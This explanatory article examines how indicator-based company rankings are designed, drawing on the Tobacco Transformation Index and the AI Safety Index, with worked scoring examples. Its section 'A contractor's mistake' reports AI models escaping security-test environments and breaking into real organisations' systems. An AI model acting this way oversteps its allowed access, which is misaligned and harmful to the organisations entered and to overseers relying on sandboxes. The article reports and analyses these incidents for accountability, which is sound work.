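# Ranking companies on the safety conduct they control: how indicator-based indexes are designed and how they have worked

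## What is an indicator-based ranking of companies?

An indicator-based ranking, or index, orders companies by a score built from many questions about their conduct. It usually concerns a harm or public need that the companies' products affect, such as smoking deaths, poor diets, access to medicine or the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers answer the same questions for every company in the field, turn the answers into points, add them up and publish the results in a table. The publisher hopes that companies that dislike their place in the table will change their conduct.

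The format came to AI from other industries. The Access to Medicine Index ranks pharmaceutical companies by what they do for the health of underserved populations. The Access to Nutrition Index assesses food and drink manufacturers on what they sell and how they market it. Ranking Digital Rights scores internet and telecommunications companies on how they treat their users' privacy and freedom of expression. The medicine and nutrition indexes were among the models for the Tobacco Transformation Index, according to the Foundation for Smoke-Free World's *Tobacco Transformation Index Stakeholder Consultation Report*. The foundation, a nonprofit funded by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International, put the index out to tender in September 2018 and planned to first publish it in September 2020. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their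 main models. It first appeared in October 2023 and reached its third edition in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ranks AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reached its fourth edition in July 2026.

### From a policy to a place in the table

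An *indicator* is one question about a company's conduct that receives its own score. It contains one or more *metrics*, which are requirements or measurements that a researcher can check individually. Indicators on the same subject, such as marketing or risk assessment, form a *domain*; the tobacco index calls this a "category" and divides it into subcategories. Each item at every level has a *weight*, which is its share of the level above. Researchers apply the weights to calculate each company's *score*, then sort the scores to determine its *rank*. Many indexes also sort their indicators by type. *Commitment* indicators cover what a company promises, *performance* indicators what it does or achieves, and *transparency* indicators what it discloses.

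Suppose a researcher is using the *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* (2020) to score Halden Tobacco, an invented cigarette maker. Halden has published a policy on harm reduction, which in this industry means moving smokers to less dangerous products or helping them to quit. The researcher checks the policy against the indicator on harm reduction strategy, which has four metrics worth two points each. Where a metric joins two requirements with a capitalised AND, a company that meets only one of them gets one point.

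| What the metric requires | What Halden's policy contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the company's role in tobacco-related death and disease AND formally commit to reducing them | An acknowledgement, no commitment | 1 |
| A policy to phase out high-risk products AND offer reduced-risk ones | Both | 2 |
| A comprehensive explanation of the business risks and opportunities | A full explanation | 2 |
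| Goals that are measurable AND time-bound | A sales target with no date | 1 |

Halden has six of eight possible points. The researcher divides six by eight and multiplies by five, which gives 3.75 on the index's scale of 0 to 5.

This indicator makes up 25% of its subcategory, the subcategory 80% of its category, and the category 10% of the whole index. Multiplying these three weights gives the indicator's *effective weight*, its share of the final score, which is 2%. So the policy has earned Halden 0.075 of a point out of a possible 0.1, and rewriting it to satisfy every metric would add another 0.025. Halden would gain much more by changing what it sells, because the indicator on the ratio of reduced-risk to high-risk products sold, by volume, has an effective weight of 12.6%.

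The researchers repeat the exercise for the other 34 indicators. Suppose Halden's total comes to 2.1 and five companies have more. Halden is sixth.

### How a publisher builds one

Designing an index starts with deciding what it will cover. The *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* limited the index to harm reduction and left out the other environmental and social matters that investors track. It also excluded companies' activities outside tobacco and nicotine, on the ground that when a cigarette maker moves into another business, its customers may simply buy another company's cigarettes. At consultation meetings held by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2019, some participants wanted to include subjects such as climate change and human rights so that investors would have everything in one place. A strong majority feared that this would dilute the focus on health.

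The next step is to choose the companies. For tobacco, the team used cigarette volume and revenue to select 15 companies, which accounted for about 90% of the world's tobacco sales by volume in 2019. The Future of Life Institute had no such simple measure. It started from a public leaderboard of AI models as of 11 April 2026, considered which developers were still investing in the most capable systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no model near the top of the leaderboard at that date, for one more edition. These judgement calls matter because a company left off the list is not ranked, however it behaves.

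Then the designers draft the indicators. For the tobacco index, each indicator had to matter to the goal, rest on information that researchers could get, and concern something that management can reasonably control or influence. The tobacco team published a draft for public comment in May 2020 and later dropped an entire category, which covered the transition of the supply chain, including support for tobacco farmers. The people it consulted did not agree that the category was relevant, and the team thought it knew too little to score companies fairly. Some subjects that everybody agrees are important are also left out because researchers can't get the information. For example, the Future of Life Institute cannot assess what AI developers spend on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), because companies rarely disclose it. The final tobacco list has 35 indicators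 and the AI list has 37, each divided into six groups.

Most of the evidence is material the companies publish. For the tobacco index, the research firm Euromonitor International read annual reports, codes of conduct and press releases, interviewed people in the trade, and sent researchers into shops to record products and prices. It estimated figures that companies did not publish, particularly on marketing and capital investment. The Future of Life Institute gathered developers' technical documents, research papers, news reports and test results up to an *evidence cut-off* of 3 June 2026, after which it did not count new information. It also emailed the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five replied.

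Both rankings rely partly on companies' unverified accounts of their own conduct. The tobacco team did not check whether companies apply the marketing policies that earn them points. The Future of Life Institute writes that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. A company that describes itself favorably therefore has an advantage in both rankings, at least on indicators that depend on documents.

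Before scoring, the publisher may show each company the data about it. Under the *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology*, companies could point out misreadings and supply figures, which Euromonitor then checked. They could also comment on the proposed indicators and weights. Such reviews catch errors and give the ranked companies some influence over their own assessment. The foundation had kept tobacco companies out of the 2019 meetings so that other participants could speak without worrying about industry influence, and brought them in only afterwards.

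Scoring can be mostly arithmetic or mostly judgement. Halden's number came from a formula that another researcher with the same evidence could largely reproduce. The Future of Life Institute gives its evidence to a panel of experts (seven in 2026). Each expert grades every company with a letter in each domain they review, and decides which indicators in that domain matter most. The institute averages these grades into domain scores, then averages the domain scores into an overall grade.

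The last step is publication. A publisher that wants credibility prints the evidence with the table so that companies and critics can dispute the scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence sheets and the companies' survey answers, but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The order of the companies can also cause disagreement. Participants in the tobacco consultation worried that the company at the top of any table would make use of its position, and they favoured listing companies from "bad" to "less-bad".

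### How the table is supposed to change a company

The publisher of a ranking cannot force the companies in it to change. The designers of the tobacco index said that it could not produce change alone and would work by informing people with more direct influence. The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as "reputational pressure" to counter competition that may reward profit over safety.

Participants in the tobacco consultation most wanted the ranking to reach investors and company managers. A shareholder who sees that a rival scores better can ask the board why, vote accordingly, or sell. However, several participants told the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World that investors would get more from the underlying data, which they could use in their own analyses, than from the ranking itself.

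Governments can use the same table to decide which companies to monitor and what rules to write. Business customers can use it to choose suppliers. Exame gives the example of a personnel department that is trying out an AI model to screen job applications and needs to know how the supplier tests for bias. Individual consumers are less likely to use the table, at least in tobacco, where virtually everyone at the consultation accepted that smokers were unlikely to engage with an index. Employees who already want a change can point to their company's poor rank when they ask colleagues for support and management for a budget. Rivals read the table too, and the foundation's theory was that if one company sees an advantage in doing better, its competitors may follow.

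Many of these readers will first see the ranking in the press. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported companies' grades in the AI Safety Index and their changes in rank, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. A journalist can report a rank and a change of rank in one line, which is harder to do with 37 indicators. Changes in rank can be reported only once an index has a second edition. Participants at several of the tobacco meetings thought that an index is valuable less because of its first publication than because companies know another is coming. Others doubted that tobacco companies would ever care. People with experience of indexes replied that earlier ones had met the same scepticism.

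### Private and state-owned companies

A ranking puts less pressure on a company that has no outside shareholders. A listed company has to publish accounts, and anyone can buy its shares and raise the ranking at its annual meeting. A privately held company answers to a few owners, who may see no reason to disclose anything. A state-owned company belongs to the same government that campaigners would ask to regulate it. Participants in the tobacco consultation noted that some state monopolies are exempt from public disclosure requirements, which leaves researchers with less to score. They debated whether to apply some indicators only to certain types of company or to draw up two separate rankings.

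Even if an index worked perfectly on every listed tobacco company, it would not affect about half of the cigarettes sold by the 15 companies in the Tobacco Transformation Index. The *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* classes nine of the companies as publicly traded, three as privately held and three as state-owned. On its figures for 2019, the state-owned companies sold about 2.4 trillion of the 15 companies' 4.9 trillion cigarettes, or 48%. Nearly all of those 2.4 trillion came from China National Tobacco, which sold more than three times as many cigarettes as Philip Morris International.

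AI developers are harder to classify as listed or private because their ownership is changing. Anthropic was still private when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026, and Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reported its stock market flotation later that year. Ownership also does not determine how a company responds to being ranked. Anthropic and OpenAI, both unlisted at the time, answered the institute's 2026 survey, while Alibaba Cloud, part of a listed group, did not. A private developer still needs customers, lenders and engineers, and engineers with other job offers may care how their employer ranks.

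### Product tests, certificates, audits and country rankings

A product test measures something a company sells. A company ranking may include such tests. The Future of Life Institute's ranking uses results from four sets of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, but these are four of its 37 indicators. A company whose model does well on the benchmarks can still score badly on whistleblower protection. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does not measure product quality at all. It scores only what a developer discloses, so a developer with a very good model can get a low score.

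A certificate shows that a company has met a written standard. Typically, the company applies, an assessor compares it with the standard, and every applicant can pass. A ranking covers companies that didn't ask to be included, and coming first does not mean that a company has met a standard. For example, the top grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index was a C+.

Auditors can see records that the public cannot, so they can find out whether a company's staff follow its policies. But they commonly report to the company, and outsiders may never learn what they found. The voluntary accord that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 follows this pattern. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, it calls for an external party to assess each company's safety practices and for a committee of the company's board to receive the findings. A team compiling an index publishes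 its conclusions, but it mostly has to take a company's policies as written.

A ranking of countries scores governments on their laws or on results such as smoking rates. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World wanted some of this information because what a tobacco company can sell depends heavily on local rules, so it planned to publish fact sheets on 36 countries alongside its company ranking. A few participants proposed ranking the countries too. Most wanted the fact sheets to provide only background, and several warned that governments would react badly to anything that looked like a judgment of their policies. The company ranking still had a problem: when a company offers no reduced-risk products in a country that bans them, someone has to decide whether the company or the government is responsible for the score of zero.

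## Which conduct does a company's management control?

If the law stops a company's managers from selling a product that would earn points, a score of zero tells readers little about those managers. The *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* includes a *control rule* meant to prevent such results. Indicators should focus on matters that management has "reasonable ability to control or influence", and each metric must describe something "within the realm of possibility for company management to implement".

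A company controls whether it has a policy against selling to children, but it only influences how many cigarettes it sells, because smokers, rival companies and tax authorities also affect sales. If the designers had written "control" alone, they would have had to drop sales, the category with the most weight in the index. The companion test is stricter, but they list it only among the principles for commitment and transparency indicators, which researchers score from documents. Performance indicators, such as sales and prices, have to meet only the looser rule.

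### Two companies and four bans

Suppose Halden Tobacco and a second invented company, Merrow Tobacco, each sell cigarettes in ten countries. One of the index's indicators is the number of countries where a company offers reduced-risk products divided by the number where it offers high-risk ones. Four of Halden's countries ban reduced-risk products, while none of Merrow's do.

| | Halden | Merrow |
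|---|---|---|
| Countries where it sells cigarettes | 10 | 10 |
| Countries where it offers reduced-risk products | 5 | 6 |
| Ratio as the index calculates it | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Countries that ban reduced-risk products | 4 | 0 |
| Ratio among countries that allow them | 5/6 = 0.83 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Merrow leads on the index's ratio, but Halden leads by a wide margin if a researcher excludes the countries with bans. Halden has entered five of the six markets open to it, while Merrow has entered six of its ten.

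The Tobacco Transformation Index's *Response to Industry Feedback* (2020), which collects tobacco companies' comments without naming them, includes a proposal for this calculation. It would count only the countries that allow reduced-risk products and score each company on the share of those countries where it sells them. The index team did not adopt the proposal. It replied that it saw transforming the industry as a global task and wanted to show where companies' efforts were uneven.

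That reply has some merit. If 80% of Halden's customers live in the four countries with bans, most of them cannot buy a safer product from Halden, whoever is to blame. The adjusted ratio of 0.83 better reflects how hard Halden's managers have tried, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know how many smokers have an alternative. Halden may also share the blame if it lobbied for the bans to protect its cigarettes, or entered those countries after the bans were in force.

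### The controllability principle and the case against it

The idea behind the rule is what management accountants call the *controllability principle*, that managers should be judged only on results they can affect. A head office that follows it holds a factory manager accountable for the materials her plant wastes but not for the plant's share of the head office's rent. This seems fair, and it protects her incentive to work, because extra effort gains her little if luck decides her bonus. Similarly, a company has little reason to try to improve its rank if that rank depends mostly on national laws.

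The main objection rests on a result that the economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). He studied an employer who cannot watch an employee work and has to base pay on results. He showed that the employer should also take account of a second measurement if and only if it adds information about the employee's effort, whether or not the employee can affect that measurement.

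Let *a* be the effort, *x* the result and *y* the second measurement. The employer can ignore *y* only if the joint probability density of the two has the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Here effort appears only in the part of the formula that depends on *x*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about effort from *y*. In every other case, the employer can write a better contract by using *y*.

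For example, suppose Halden's cigarette sales fall by 10% in a year. If total cigarette sales in its countries fell by 12%, Halden held on to its customers better than its rivals did. If total sales fell by only 3%, Halden shrank faster than the market, as it would if it were withdrawing its cigarettes. Halden has little control over the size of the market, and a researcher who ignores the market cannot tell these two cases apart. Some tobacco companies complained that the real index, the Tobacco Transformation Index, did not consider whether a manufacturer or market forces had caused a fall in sales. The index team accepted this limitation and promised background information on each country, which would not affect the scores.

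Rick Antle and Joel Demski applied Holmström's result to accounting in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (1988). In their terms, a manager controls a measure if her actions change the probabilities of its possible values. Whether the measure is useful depends instead on what the evaluator already knows. The market's total sales are useful even though Halden has little control over them. Halden has full control over the text of its marketing code, but the text would add little if researchers already had audited records of how Halden markets its products.

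This theory is a limited guide to rankings. It describes an employer who understands how effort affects results and who sets one person's pay, whereas the publisher of a ranking knows much less and has to convince outsiders that the scores are fair. The theory justifies using the market's decline to correct Halden's figure, so that Halden gets less credit for a 10% fall in sales when everyone else's fell by 12%. It does not justify giving Halden points for the market's decline as if Halden had caused it.

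### From written policies to deaths

Management has the most control over the company's documents and the least over the effects of its products, with a gradual decline in between. Multiplying the weights in the *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* gives the share of a company's score that depends on each kind of conduct.

| Kind of conduct | What else affects it | Share of the score |
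|---|---|---|
| Written policies and disclosure | Very little | 27.75% |
| Spending on research, equipment, acquisitions and marketing | Legal requirements, which businesses are for sale | 27.25% |
| Product range | Bans and other regulation | 8% |
| Price | Excise taxes, retailers, illegal trade | 2% |
| Sales | Smokers' preferences, rivals, taxes | 35% |
| How customers use the product | Customers | 0% |
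| Deaths and disease | Past smoking, medical care, other companies' products | 0% |

A company's board can set policy and decide what to spend, although companies told the Tobacco Transformation Index team that regulators force some marketing costs on them, such as changes to packaging. Companies have less control over prices. Governments typically tax cigarettes more heavily than reduced-risk products, so an excise increase can change the price gap between them without any decision by the manufacturer. The index team acknowledged that taxes and pricing affect sales revenue, so it gave more weight to the number of products sold.

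The conduct that management controls most fully is often the least directly connected to harm. A policy to phase out cigarettes, for example, prevents no disease until the company sells fewer of them. When the tobacco index's designers revised their draft, they cut the weight of capital allocation because a large investment does not necessarily reduce harm, and raised the weight of sales because sales contribute to harm directly. This shifted weight from decisions that management makes alone to sales, which also depend on customers and competitors, although the designers also raised the weights of strategy and marketing.

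The Tobacco Transformation Index does not score companies on deaths. A smoker who falls ill this year may have smoked several companies' brands over forty years, and no formula can divide the illness fairly among current managers. The index's *Preliminary Country Indicators* (2020), a plan for fact sheets on individual countries, includes death rates and disease figures instead.

AI rankings have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that harms such as wrongful deaths and the erosion of users' independent thinking are hard to attribute to companies or compare between them. One of its indicators covers both serious incidents and how the company responded, which is a sensible way to deal with partial control. Although the French developer Mistral did not choose to be targeted by the hackers who stole its source code, it decided how to protect the code and what to tell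 the public after the theft.

### National laws and state owners

Companies told the index team that their scores would depend on where they operate, citing India and Australia as countries that ban certain reduced-risk products. The team answered with the country fact sheets, which were to cover more than 50 items, including taxes, advertising rules, bans on reduced-risk products and the tobacco industry's share of employment.

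In May 2020 the team told companies that it envisaged a ranking for each country in future editions. The final methodology, published later that year, listed geographic context as a limitation, but the team promised only to evaluate whether country rankings or some other adjustment was feasible. Two years later, the team was still considering whether to include national legislation in the scores, according to TobaccoIntelligence's *How much are tobacco companies really doing to support harm reduction?* (2022).

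Some companies also have more control than others. A multinational can choose where to launch a product first and can leave a country altogether, while a company that sells in only one country has neither option. Either may be able to change the law by lobbying, so even a ban is not always outside a company's influence. One metric in the tobacco index gives points to companies that commit to supporting harm reduction in their dealings with governments and to staying out of lobbying that undermines it.

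How much a state-owned company's management controls depends on whether "management" includes the owner. The director of a state tobacco monopoly probably cannot phase out cigarettes without approval from a minister, who may not want to give it because the treasury depends on the revenue. If only the director counts as management, the company has little control and deserves some allowance. If the owner counts too, the monopoly has more control than any private company, because its owner can also change the law. The Tobacco Transformation Index team planned to record the state's share in tobacco companies on the fact sheets and comment that state ownership may be a disincentive to change.

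There is a good argument for including the owner when judging a company. Directors of private companies need their shareholders' support too, and an index that excused every director whose owners preferred cigarettes could criticise few companies. It is also hard to decide which companies should get an allowance for state ownership. The *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* classes Egypt's Eastern Company as publicly traded, but according to a note to the same list, the Egyptian investment ministry owns 50.5% of it. The Japanese government owns a third of Japan Tobacco.

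### Brands that a company sells to someone else

A company has full control over whether to sell one of its brands, but no control over what the buyer then does with it. Suppose Halden sells 100 billion cigarettes a year and the equivalent of 10 billion in reduced-risk products, so its ratio of reduced-risk products to cigarettes is 0.10. If it sells another manufacturer a brand that accounts for 50 billion of those cigarettes, its ratio doubles to 0.20, even though every smoker can still buy the same cigarettes.

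This is a serious weakness in an index that rewards a shift in sales. The volume ratio and its change over three years together make up about 25% of the tobacco score. If Halden's buyer is one of the 15 ranked companies, the buyer's ratio gets worse and the index still counts the 50 billion cigarettes. If the buyer is a smaller, unranked company, the index no longer counts them. Some indicators count spending on acquisitions of high-risk businesses against the buyer, but none of the 35 deals with the seller. TobaccoIntelligence reported in 2022 that the team was reviewing how to score divestments, because the products stay on the market.

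A publisher could keep counting the brand against Halden for a few years. This would remove the reward, but it would also make Halden's score depend on the buyer, who might double the brand's sales or close it down. The publisher could instead recalculate earlier years as if Halden had never owned the brand. Halden would then get no credit for a sudden improvement, though its current ratio would still be 0.20. The publisher could correct that too by giving companies credit only for cigarettes they have stopped making, not for those they have transferred to another company.

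### A contractor's mistake

AI developers hire outside firms to test whether their models can break into computer systems. In 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli security company. The test environments had internet access when they should not have. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure at his company.

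On a strict reading of the control rule, the developers should lose no points for this mistake. But they did control the choice of contractor and the terms they agreed to, and they could have asked for proof that the tests were isolated. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents, accepts that the tester's equipment is often beyond the customer's reach. It recommends that contracts cover the equipment as well as the individual test, so a customer can find out later whether a fault affected its own results. Developers also influence how a model behaves once it is outside the test. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's account that its model stopped when it realised it had entered real systems.

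The developers had the most control over what they told the public. Irregular says the breaches had a single cause and that it informed all four companies in late July. Constantin reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) that the companies then disclosed the breaches separately, and that Google was last. According to Engadget, Google had not thought disclosure was necessary, because the organisations had suffered no harm.

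A ranking that counted known incidents in early August would have marked down Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but not Google, which had not yet said anything. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the contractor declined to say that week whether other clients were affected. A count would also favour developers that never hire outside testers, even though the Future of Life Institute treats outside testing as good practice.

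Under Holmström's test, the fault is weak evidence about which of the four developers was most careful, because it affected all of them. It would be stronger evidence if another client had checked its test environment and found the fault in time, but Irregular's silence kept outsiders from learning whether one had. The speed and completeness of each developer's disclosure are a better basis for a score. The institute's July 2026 ranking covers none of this because its evidence cut-off came before the disclosures.

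### Customers that a developer cannot see

Developers may know even less about what their military customers do. The Future of Life Institute cites press reports that Anthropic's model Claude may have helped select a school in Iran as a target for a US strike in February 2026, which killed many children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. When reporters pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in such a strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

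The institute's indicator on military use mostly concerns decisions a developer can make: whether to supply armed forces, under what policy, with what safeguards and how openly. But its reviewers also considered reported consequences. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and the institute notes that Anthropic was the only company whose military work they explicitly weighed.

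A developer that cannot see what a customer is doing may have chosen that arrangement, so the lack of visibility should not by itself excuse the developer. OpenAI lists running its models only in the cloud among the safeguards in its agreement with the US Defense Department. Meta has promoted its open models to governments by saying that governments can download the models, train them further on classified data and run them on their own devices. If a ranking excluded all use that a developer cannot observe, companies could improve their scores by giving up the means to observe it.

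A developer also controls the contract terms it agrees to. The Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost the contract. Mistral's chief executive, by contrast, disclaims responsibility for how military customers use its models. Neither company directs what soldiers do, but a ranking can still distinguish between them by scoring the terms they agreed to.

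The case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows where a line might go between a company's own decisions and what others do with its models. Norinco, a state-owned defence company, has presented a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's technology. Anyone can download the models DeepSeek publishes, so Norinco may not have needed DeepSeek's help. A US official has alleged that DeepSeek also gave China's military and intelligence services access to more than its public models, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about this. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek chose to give that access, and a ranking could fairly score the choice. The vehicle alone shows only that DeepSeek had earlier chosen to publish its models without effective limits on who uses them.

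### Ways to adjust a score

The simplest adjustment is to exclude whatever management does not control. For example, the tobacco index's research indicators leave out spending that the law requires. Exclusion is easy to explain, but it can leave very little to score. A company with ten markets, nine of which ban reduced-risk products, would get a perfect ratio for selling them in the tenth. Strict exclusion across the whole tobacco index would remove sales and prices and leave mainly documents and budgets.

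A publisher can instead compare companies within peer groups, such as state monopolies or companies selling in the same country. Companies in a group face similar conditions, so the publisher doesn't have to estimate how much those conditions matter. But a group may contain too few companies to rank. China National Tobacco sold about 2.31 trillion cigarettes in 2019, while legal sales in China were about 2.35 trillion, so a ranking for China would in effect contain one company. Separate groups also make it harder to see whether the best state monopoly is doing worse than the worst listed company.

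Another option is to multiply the score by a factor that compensates for difficult conditions. This keeps all the companies in one table, but their order can depend on the factor chosen. Halden's ratio was 0.50 and Merrow's 0.60, so Halden ranks higher only if the factor is above 1.2. A publisher would need good evidence about the effect of bans to justify choosing 1.3 rather than 1.1. It would also need to publish the calculation, which the tobacco designers did not do for the multiplier they used to compare companies' conduct in richer and poorer countries.

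Finally, a publisher can leave the score unadjusted and print the context beside it, as the tobacco team did with its fact sheets. This avoids arbitrary numbers and lets readers adjust for the context themselves, but few will. To correct a multinational's score, a reader would have to look up dozens of countries and work out how much of the company's business was in each, and a journalist reporting the ranks is unlikely to try.

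Before its expert reviewers grade companies, the Future of Life Institute gives them a description of China's regulatory system and a list of relevant American and European provisions, but no rule for turning either into points. Experts are more likely than ordinary readers to use such material well, but each may adjust for regulation by a different amount. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, neither the companies nor the public can find out how large those adjustments were.

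## Should a company get credit for obeying the law?

The *2020 Tobacco Transformation Index Methodology* adds a second principle to the control rule, that companies should be "neither rewarded nor penalized for simply following applicable law". The reasoning behind the two is similar. If the law requires a health warning on every cigarette pack, readers learn little about a company's managers from the fact that it prints one.

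To apply this *compliance principle*, a researcher has to know the *legal baseline*, which is the conduct the law already requires of a company. The baseline varies between countries and changes over time, so the same practice can be required of one company and voluntary for its competitor.

### Research spending and advertising bans

The tobacco index applies the principle most clearly in how it scores research spending. One indicator measures a company's research spending on high-risk products as a share of its net sales, and a lower share is better. Another measures the ratio of research spending on reduced-risk products to research spending on high-risk ones, and a higher ratio is better. Both exclude spending that the law requires, and together they make up 10.5% of the final score.

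Suppose Halden Tobacco, the invented cigarette maker, spends $30 million on cigarette research, of which $20 million pays for emissions tests that regulators demand. It spends another $15 million on research into reduced-risk products, including $5 million on compulsory tests. Halden's ratio of reduced-risk research to cigarette research is 15/30, or 0.5, if everything counts. Without the compulsory tests, it is 10/10, or 1.0. The second figure is fairer, because the emissions tests don't show that Halden wants to sell more cigarettes. But excluding compulsory tests gives Halden a reason to label as much of its cigarette research as possible "compliance", and outsiders would struggle to check that label.

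The index does not make the same exclusion elsewhere. If a law forces Halden to buy machines that print tax stamps on cigarette packs, the cost counts against it as capital spending on high-risk products. The marketing indicators err in Halden's favour, because they would give it credit for obeying advertising bans. A company that sells mainly in countries with such bans will probably spend little on advertising cigarettes, and low spending earns points.

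### Points for restating the law and for admitting breaches

The indicators that researchers score from documents fit the principle less well. On one metric, a company earns points if its marketing policy has specific provisions on health warnings and advertising. Many governments already regulate both under a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco control, so a company can earn these points by copying its legal duties into its policy. The designers argue that a good policy "helps address regulatory gaps", but this applies only where the law has gaps.

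The indicator on breaches of marketing law, worth 4.5% of the total score, is stranger. Its two metrics are whether the company publishes the number and details of reported breaches, and whether it publishes what it did to correct them. The indicator deducts nothing for the breaches themselves, so Halden would get full marks if it broke the law forty times and published everything, while its invented rival Merrow Tobacco would get zero for a single breach it said nothing about. The metrics also make no provision for a company with no breaches to report.

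The designers can reply that they are rewarding disclosure, which is often voluntary and may help prevent further breaches. That is reasonable, and deducting points for every breach a company admits would encourage it to admit fewer. But the subcategory is called "Marketing Compliance", so readers will expect the top company to be the one that complies best. The index team also did not audit the violation counts that companies recorded, so a company could score well with an incomplete list. It would be better to count breaches from court and regulatory records and score the company's own disclosure separately.

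### Four ways to score a practice that the law requires

A publisher can choose between four rules:

- *Exclusion*: drop any item that the law requires of the company, and average the rest.
- *Margin scoring*: score only what the company does beyond the legal baseline.
- *Practice scoring*: score what the company does, whatever its reason.
- *Annotated scoring*: score the practice in the same way, and publish the legal baseline beside the score.

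Suppose Halden sells cigarettes only in one country and Merrow only in another, and both print health warnings that cover 50% of the pack. Halden's country requires exactly that coverage, but Merrow's requires no warning, so Merrow prints one by choice. An indicator gives one point for every 10% of the pack covered, up to five points. Each company scores a total of 27 points on nine other indicators of equal weight.

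Under exclusion, Halden's total is 27/9, or 3.0, and Merrow's is 32/10, or 3.2. Under margin scoring, Halden gets no points for its warnings because it does only what the law requires, so its total is 27/10, or 2.7. The table also shows how Halden would score if its warnings broke the law by covering only 30% of the pack, or exceeded it by covering 60%.

| Rule | Merrow: 50%, by choice | Halden: 50%, as required | Halden: 30%, breaking the law | Halden: 60%, exceeding the law |
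|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Margin scoring | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Practice scoring | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Annotated scoring | 3.2 (law requires 0%) | 3.2 (law requires 50%) | 3.0 (law requires 50%) | 3.2 (law requires 50%) |

Excluding the indicator for Halden alone hides a breach, since Halden gets 3.0 whether or not it obeys the law. Halden also gets no credit when it prints larger warnings than the law requires. A publisher could keep the two companies' totals comparable by dropping the indicator for both, but then Merrow would get no credit for a warning it chose to print.

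Margin scoring also hides the breach unless the researcher allows negative scores. With that change, Halden would lose two points for covering 20% less of the pack than the law requires, bringing its total to 2.5. A harder problem to fix is that Halden scores lower than Merrow even when Halden's warnings are larger, so a reader using the table to see which company warns its customers better would choose the wrong one.

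Practice scoring gets that comparison right, apart from the cap at five points, but gives Halden credit for a decision its government made. Annotated scoring produces the same totals and shows readers who made the decision. It also exposes the breach, because readers can compare Halden's 30% with the required 50%. It takes more research, however, because someone has to establish the law in every country for every indicator.

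### Who deserves the credit?

Opponents of giving credit for compliance say it rewards companies for governments' work. If every cigarette maker in a country prints the same warning because the law requires it, an investor learns almost nothing about which company would print one elsewhere. The investor learns more from Merrow's warning, which was voluntary. This is a strong argument for a reader who wants to judge managers, and it follows from the same reasoning as the control rule.

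But a customer benefits from a warning whatever the company's reason for printing it. Companies also break laws, so a researcher cannot assume compliance. And a rule that gives no credit for compliance puts companies in strict jurisdictions at a disadvantage. Under margin scoring, Halden scores half a point lower than Merrow only because Halden's government acted.

Required practices may also last longer than voluntary ones. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. A company can't repeal a law on its own, though a legislature can. A reader who cares about future harm might therefore prefer a legal duty to a promise, even though the promise is better evidence about the company's managers at the time they made it.

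Denying credit is also unfair to companies that acted early. If Merrow prints warnings for ten years and its country then makes them compulsory, its total under margin scoring falls from 3.2 to 2.7, though its packs have not changed. Food rankings have a similar problem with the international code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which is law in some countries and only a recommendation in others.

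Annotated scoring is probably the best default, because it reports the practice correctly and lets readers consider whether the company had a choice. A publisher that wants to identify leaders can calculate a separate margin score from the same data. The margin score should not replace the main score, because companies would then have a reason to want weak laws.

### Lobbying against a law

Halden has to obey its country's warning law, but it chose to oppose the bill. Lobbying is voluntary even when it concerns a compulsory practice, so a ranking can score it under any of the four rules. Scoring lobbying also partly answers the complaint about rewarding governments' work. If one company campaigned for the warning law and another against it, practice scoring gives them the same points for their warnings, but a lobbying indicator can distinguish them.

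The tobacco index gives points to companies that disclose whom they pay to lobby, on what subjects and with what aims. It also asks whether a company's lobbying policy applies to outside lobbyists. These indicators measure openness more than conduct. A company that openly opposed a health law could earn all the points for disclosure, though it should lose points elsewhere for failing to commit to supporting harm reduction.

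The Future of Life Institute judges conduct more directly, through an indicator on how developers engage with AI safety regulation. Its reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's safety law, SB 53, and for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. They credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement. They also noted that Google's political actions differ from the public message of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Readers can use a company's lobbying record to test whether it means what it says about safety.

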